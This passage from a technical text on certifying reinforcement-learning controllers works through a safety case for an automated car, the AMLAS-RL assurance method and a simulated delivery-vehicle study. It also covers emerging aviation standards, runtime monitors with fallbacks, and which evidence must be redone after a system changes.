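Some effects can be undone or withheld, as when Tether discards a blocked command's file changes and does not forward its network requests. A sent email cannot be recalled, and sometimes the agent cannot determine whether an email was sent. Agenra therefore counts a failed attempt to send against the limit and rolls nothing back. This prevents a duplicate if the first message arrived, but if it didn't, someone has to authorise another attempt. For calls that cannot be reversed, the safest time to ask a person is before the first step that depends on them, when little would be lost by stopping.

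## Assembling the evidence for approval

Before a learned policy may control a car or an aircraft, its developers usually have to convince someone outside their team, such as a regulator or a company's safety board, that the system is safe. They present a *safety case*, which consists of a claim about the whole system, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. The argument is needed because each piece of evidence covers only part of the claim, as when a proof about the network does not cover the brakes.

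### A safety case for the car

Suppose the car will drive only in a dry, covered test hall, behind a lead car that keeps a constant speed. The developers claim that it will avoid hitting the lead car on at least 99% of drives. The network receives an accurate closing speed and a *corrected gap*, which is the camera's estimate minus 0.8 m. The claim depends on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Support | Kind |
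|---|---|---|
| A car that follows the control envelope never collides | Theorem checked by KeYmaera X | Proved |
| The network follows the envelope in every state outside the losing set | Network verification | Proved |
| The camera overestimates the gap by at most 0.8 m | 999 calibration drives, giving a bound that holds on 99% of drives | Tested |
| Full braking achieves 5 m/s² | Brake tests on the hall's floor | Tested |
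| Decisions are at most 0.1 s apart | Separate clock that can apply the brakes | Monitored |
| The lead car keeps a constant speed | Speed monitor | Monitored |
| The car starts outside the losing set with the verified weights | Checks before the policy takes over | Monitored |

The claim that 99% of drives will be collision-free allows collisions on 1% of drives, and the bound on camera errors already accounts for all of that 1%. This leaves no allowance for brake failures, which tests cannot rule out, so a reviewer should ask the developers to lower the 99% or tighten the camera bound.

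A reviewer can find a more serious problem by comparing what each line of the table provides with what the next one requires. The camera line provides a corrected gap that is never larger than the true gap. The network line requires an input outside the losing set, because the verifier checked only those inputs. But the corrected state can be inside the losing set while the true state is still outside it.

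Suppose the true gap is 11.5 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s. The camera reads 12.3 m, so the corrected gap is 11.5 m and the network may coast. A tenth of a second later the true gap is 10.5 m and the camera reads it exactly, so the corrected gap is 9.7 m. At 10 m/s the losing set includes every gap up to 10 m, so no proof covers the network's response to this input. If the network coasts again, the true gap falls to 9.5 m and a collision is unavoidable, even though every line in the table is true.

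The developers can repair the argument by adding a rule to brake fully whenever the corrected state is in the losing set. The true state is still outside that set, so full braking works, and from a gap of 10.5 m it stops the gap from shrinking with half a metre to spare. In all other states, the argument relies on the fact that an action that is safe at one gap is also safe at any larger gap.

If the evidence relies on a monitor to detect when an assumption fails, it must also show that a safe response is still possible when the alarm comes. If the lead car brakes when the follower is already close, a collision may be unavoidable however quickly the monitor detects the braking. The developers should therefore prevent such braking, for instance with a speed controller in the lead car, and use the monitor only as a check.

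### What AMLAS requires, and what reinforcement learning changes

Richard Hawkins and colleagues published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) in 2021 to help developers build such arguments for supervised components. Each of its six stages provides a template for part of the argument, which developers fill in with evidence from that stage. If the component fails a requirement, they return to an earlier stage. Imrie and colleagues call their version for reinforcement learning AMLAS-RL.

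| Stage | Supervised component | Change for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the system and its surroundings, and assign safety requirements to the component | None |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into requirements for the model, such as a limit on missed detections | Judge sequences of steps, so the requirements overlap with those of the whole system |
| 3. Data | Set data requirements and build datasets | Write training, test and verification plans instead |
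| 4. Learning | Build and test the model, and log the design choices | Include the reward function in the log |
| 5. Verification | Check the model against its requirements | Follow a verification plan that the developers have not seen |
| 6. Deployment | Test the whole system and log erroneous outputs | Log sequences of states, since the cause may lie several steps back |

The third stage changes most. For supervised learning, AMLAS sets requirements for four properties of the data:

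- Relevance: images come from the same camera model that the deployed system uses.
- Accuracy: at least three experts check the labels on images of skin lesions.
- Balance: a year-round weather predictor has similar amounts of data for every month.
- Completeness: an outdoor security camera has images from both day and night.

A reinforcement-learning policy generates its own data, so Imrie and colleagues apply these properties to whatever produces the states, usually a simulator. Its sensor readings must resemble those of the deployed system, its dynamics must be accurate, and it must cover the operating conditions. Balance depends on the training plan, which must make the policy explore and return to states where it needs more training. Prebet and colleagues first trained their highway network behind cars that rarely braked hard, so it would probably have failed this requirement.

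The stages overlap more in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. Developers design the reward in stage 4, but it influences which states the policy visits, and so changes the data that were supposed to be final after stage 3. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap to future work.

### What the delivery vehicle showed

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated wheeled delivery vehicle. It must reach a goal before its energy runs out after 250 steps, while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in zones that could damage the cargo. The policy reads 48 range-sensor values and sets the speeds of two wheels. Training episodes could last 500 steps, twice the energy limit, to let the policy explore more.

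The developers tested the vehicle from random starting positions. The verification team did the same but also started the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. The team then used 5,000 further runs to estimate a Markov chain, which it analysed with the model checker PRISM.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Requirement* | *At least 60%* | *At most 20 on a mission* | *At most 10%* |
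| Developers, 1,000 runs | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification team, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification team, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two of its three requirements near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the third stage. The developers' tests had not revealed the problem, which is a good reason to keep the verification plan separate.

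A strict reviewer would also question the results that passed. The requirement on unsafe zones limits the time spent in them on each mission, but the evidence is an average across missions. If three quarters of missions spent 5 steps in the zones and the rest spent 47, the average would be 15.5, but a quarter of missions would put the cargo at serious risk. The team needs to report the share of missions that exceed 20 steps.

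The evidence for the 60% success rate is also weak. A vehicle with a true rate of exactly 60% would score 60.8% or more in over a third of 500-run tests. If the true rate is 60.8%, it would take about 10,000 runs to show with 95% confidence that it exceeds 60%. The drop to 57.6% near the obstacle may also be due to chance, because a vehicle with a true rate of 60% would score that low in almost a quarter of 250-run tests.

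The printed formulas for the model checker swap two outcome codes. The model uses code 2 for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal, so the formulas as printed require the vehicle to hit the obstacle on at least 60% of missions and to reach the goal on at most 10%. A reviewer can find this mistake only by comparing the formulas with the requirements stated in words. The reported results suggest that the team checked the right quantities and that the mistake is only in the text.

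Finally, Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator captures the vehicle and its environment perfectly, so all the numbers in the table describe performance in simulation. They plan to repeat the study with a physical robot.

### Where aviation rules stand

Aviation standards grade software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A for catastrophic failures down to level E for failures with no effect on safety. A higher level requires more evidence.

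The main industry standard for learned components will be ED-324, known in the United States as ARP6983. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, who are writing the standard, the first issue covers only supervised models that do not change in service, up to level C. At the time, they planned to publish it in June 2026 and to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue. EUROCAE's working-group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. An analysis of what it lacks for reinforcement learning is due on 30 June 2027.

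A policy with frozen weights does not change in service, so only its training method and the level limit can exclude it. A developer might try to avoid the restriction on training method by using supervised learning to train a second network to copy the policy. The copy would still act in a closed loop, as the early ACAS Xu networks did, so a reviewer should ask for closed-loop evidence whatever the training method.

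The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is separately preparing binding rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, dates from November 2025 and responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) reports that the proposal covers data-driven systems that assist people or work in teams with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

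Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence, published in June, adds reinforcement learning to the agency's guidance (EASA, 2026). It also adds "advanced automation", in which a human may supervise remotely or not at all. EASA accepted comments on the proposal until 12 August.

The paper isn't binding. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, describes what the paper asks of learned systems in general. It asks applicants to define the conditions the system can handle, show that its training data or scenarios represent those conditions, and show that the system copes with situations it has not seen. Since nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system, the aim is to limit and manage the remaining uncertainty. Where no human watches the system in real time, a separate oversight system may do so, much as a runtime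 monitor does.

EASA also proposes allowing a system's required assurance level to drop by one if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, except where its failure would be catastrophic.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions that the authorities can already ask applicants: whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the operator will detect declining performance or changes in the data after deployment. For the car, the second question applies directly to the monitored lines of the safety case.

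### Approving the monitor and fallback instead

A developer who cannot produce enough evidence for the policy can try to base approval on the software around it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) describes how to do this for drones, using a version of the Simplex architecture. Its fallback is called a recovery function, and another component checks incoming data before the monitor and fallback use it.

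The policy can then be approved without the usual certification evidence, but the protective components still need it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that these components need the assurance level that the policy's task would otherwise require. If the task is level A, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet level A. The requirement is as strict as before, but it applies to software that engineers can analyse with established methods.

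The developers also have to show *coverage*, meaning that in every condition where the policy will operate, some monitor can detect misbehaviour in time and some fallback can keep the system safe. If a condition isn't covered, they must add protection or forbid operation in it.

For the car, coverage can impose a speed limit. Suppose the sensor detects a car ahead at up to 80 m, and the policy may accelerate at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 26.2 m/s, the switching point is 79.8 m. At 26.3 m/s it is 80.3 m, which is beyond the sensor's range, so the fallback might start too late. If the car ahead may be stationary, the policy must therefore stay below about 94 km/h, however well it drives.

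It is less clear how far regulators accept this approach. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) stated the goal of getting the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to agree that monitors built to F3269 are sufficient. An FAA software specialist co-wrote the paper by Nagarajan and colleagues, which shows interest but is not an approval. According to the 2021 standard, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions. Following the standard gives an applicant a structured argument, but the authority can still reject it.

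In Europe, the argument fits most easily into the risk assessment for certain drone flights. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that a monitor could reduce the risk of these flights by enforcing limits on altitude, speed or area. EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An action filter also checks every output, but only against the rules its designers gave it.

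### Why a protected policy still needs its own evidence

The case against relying on protection alone is that every intervention carries some risk. Suppose the car's fallback fails in one of every 10,000 activations. With the same monitor and fallback, a policy that triggers the fallback once an hour leads to a failure every 10,000 hours on average, while one that triggers it once every 100 hours leads to a failure every million hours.

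A successful intervention can still cause harm. If one emergency stop in 1,000 leads to a collision from behind, the first policy causes one such collision every 1,000 hours. Wan and colleagues proved that a worse policy does not raise their bound on violations, but the bound covers only the stated requirement. If that requirement concerns only the gap ahead, a car that stops in time and is then hit from behind has not violated it.

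Nagarajan and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn about rapid switching between policy and fallback, and they cite earlier work in which developers receive partial credit for assurance already done on the protected function. Giving partial credit seems the better approach, because modest evidence about the policy can be very valuable when the fallback is good.

If a policy drives for 300 hours without an intervention, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it needs fewer than one intervention per 100 hours. If the fallback succeeds in all of 30,000 activations, we can conclude, also with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 10,000. Together, these results support a limit of one failure per million hours with at least 90% confidence. Direct testing would take about three million failure-free hours to support the same limit with 95% confidence.

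This shortcut assumes that the fallback is as reliable in real interventions as in its tests. A slippery floor would make this assumption false, because it makes interventions more frequent and recovery less likely. The tests should therefore include states in which earlier versions of the policy triggered the fallback, under the conditions that caused those interventions.

### What to redo after a change

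A safety case describes one version of a system. ASTM lists rapid updates as an advantage of runtime assurance, since developers can improve the protected function after certification with few changes to the approval. That advantage applies only to evidence that holds for any policy. For the car, the main consequences are:

| Evidence | Policy retrained | Environment model changed | Camera replaced |
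|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope proof | Keep | Redo, unless the changed quantity is a variable in the proof | Keep |
| Network proof | Redo | Redo | Keep if the inputs are still a gap and a speed |
| Camera error bound | Redo | Redo if the camera will meet new conditions | Redo |
| Brake tests | Keep | Redo if the road or brakes differ | Keep |
| Switching point | Keep | Recalculate | Recalculate |
| Learned monitors | Recalibrate | Recalibrate | Recalibrate if they use the camera |
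| Closed-loop tests and intervention rate | Redo | Redo | Redo |

Retraining affects even the camera bound, because it can change what the camera records. Under AMLAS-RL, the developers would return to the relevant stage with their existing documents rather than start again.

The environment model can change without any change to the software. If worn brakes achieve only 4.8 m/s² instead of 5, the losing set at 10 m/s extends to 10.4 m and the network needs a new proof. The developers could avoid this by assuming 4.5 m/s² from the start. At 10 m/s, the car would then need a gap of more than 11.1 m instead of 10 m, but moderate brake wear would not invalidate the proof.

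A more accurate sensor can also make an old switching point unsafe if it is slower. Suppose a new camera takes 0.1 seconds longer to process each image. The reaction time rises from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, and the switching point at 10 m/s moves from 14.3 to 15.8 m, before any allowance for measurement error.

Teams should treat a move from simulated to live data as they would a new sensor. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent that recommends instructions to a human controller. Its weights are frozen and its inputs have the same format as in training, but the inputs now come from radar and flight plans. Delays and missing values in those feeds can produce inputs that never occurred in the simulator, so the team has to test the agent on recorded live data before the trial begins.
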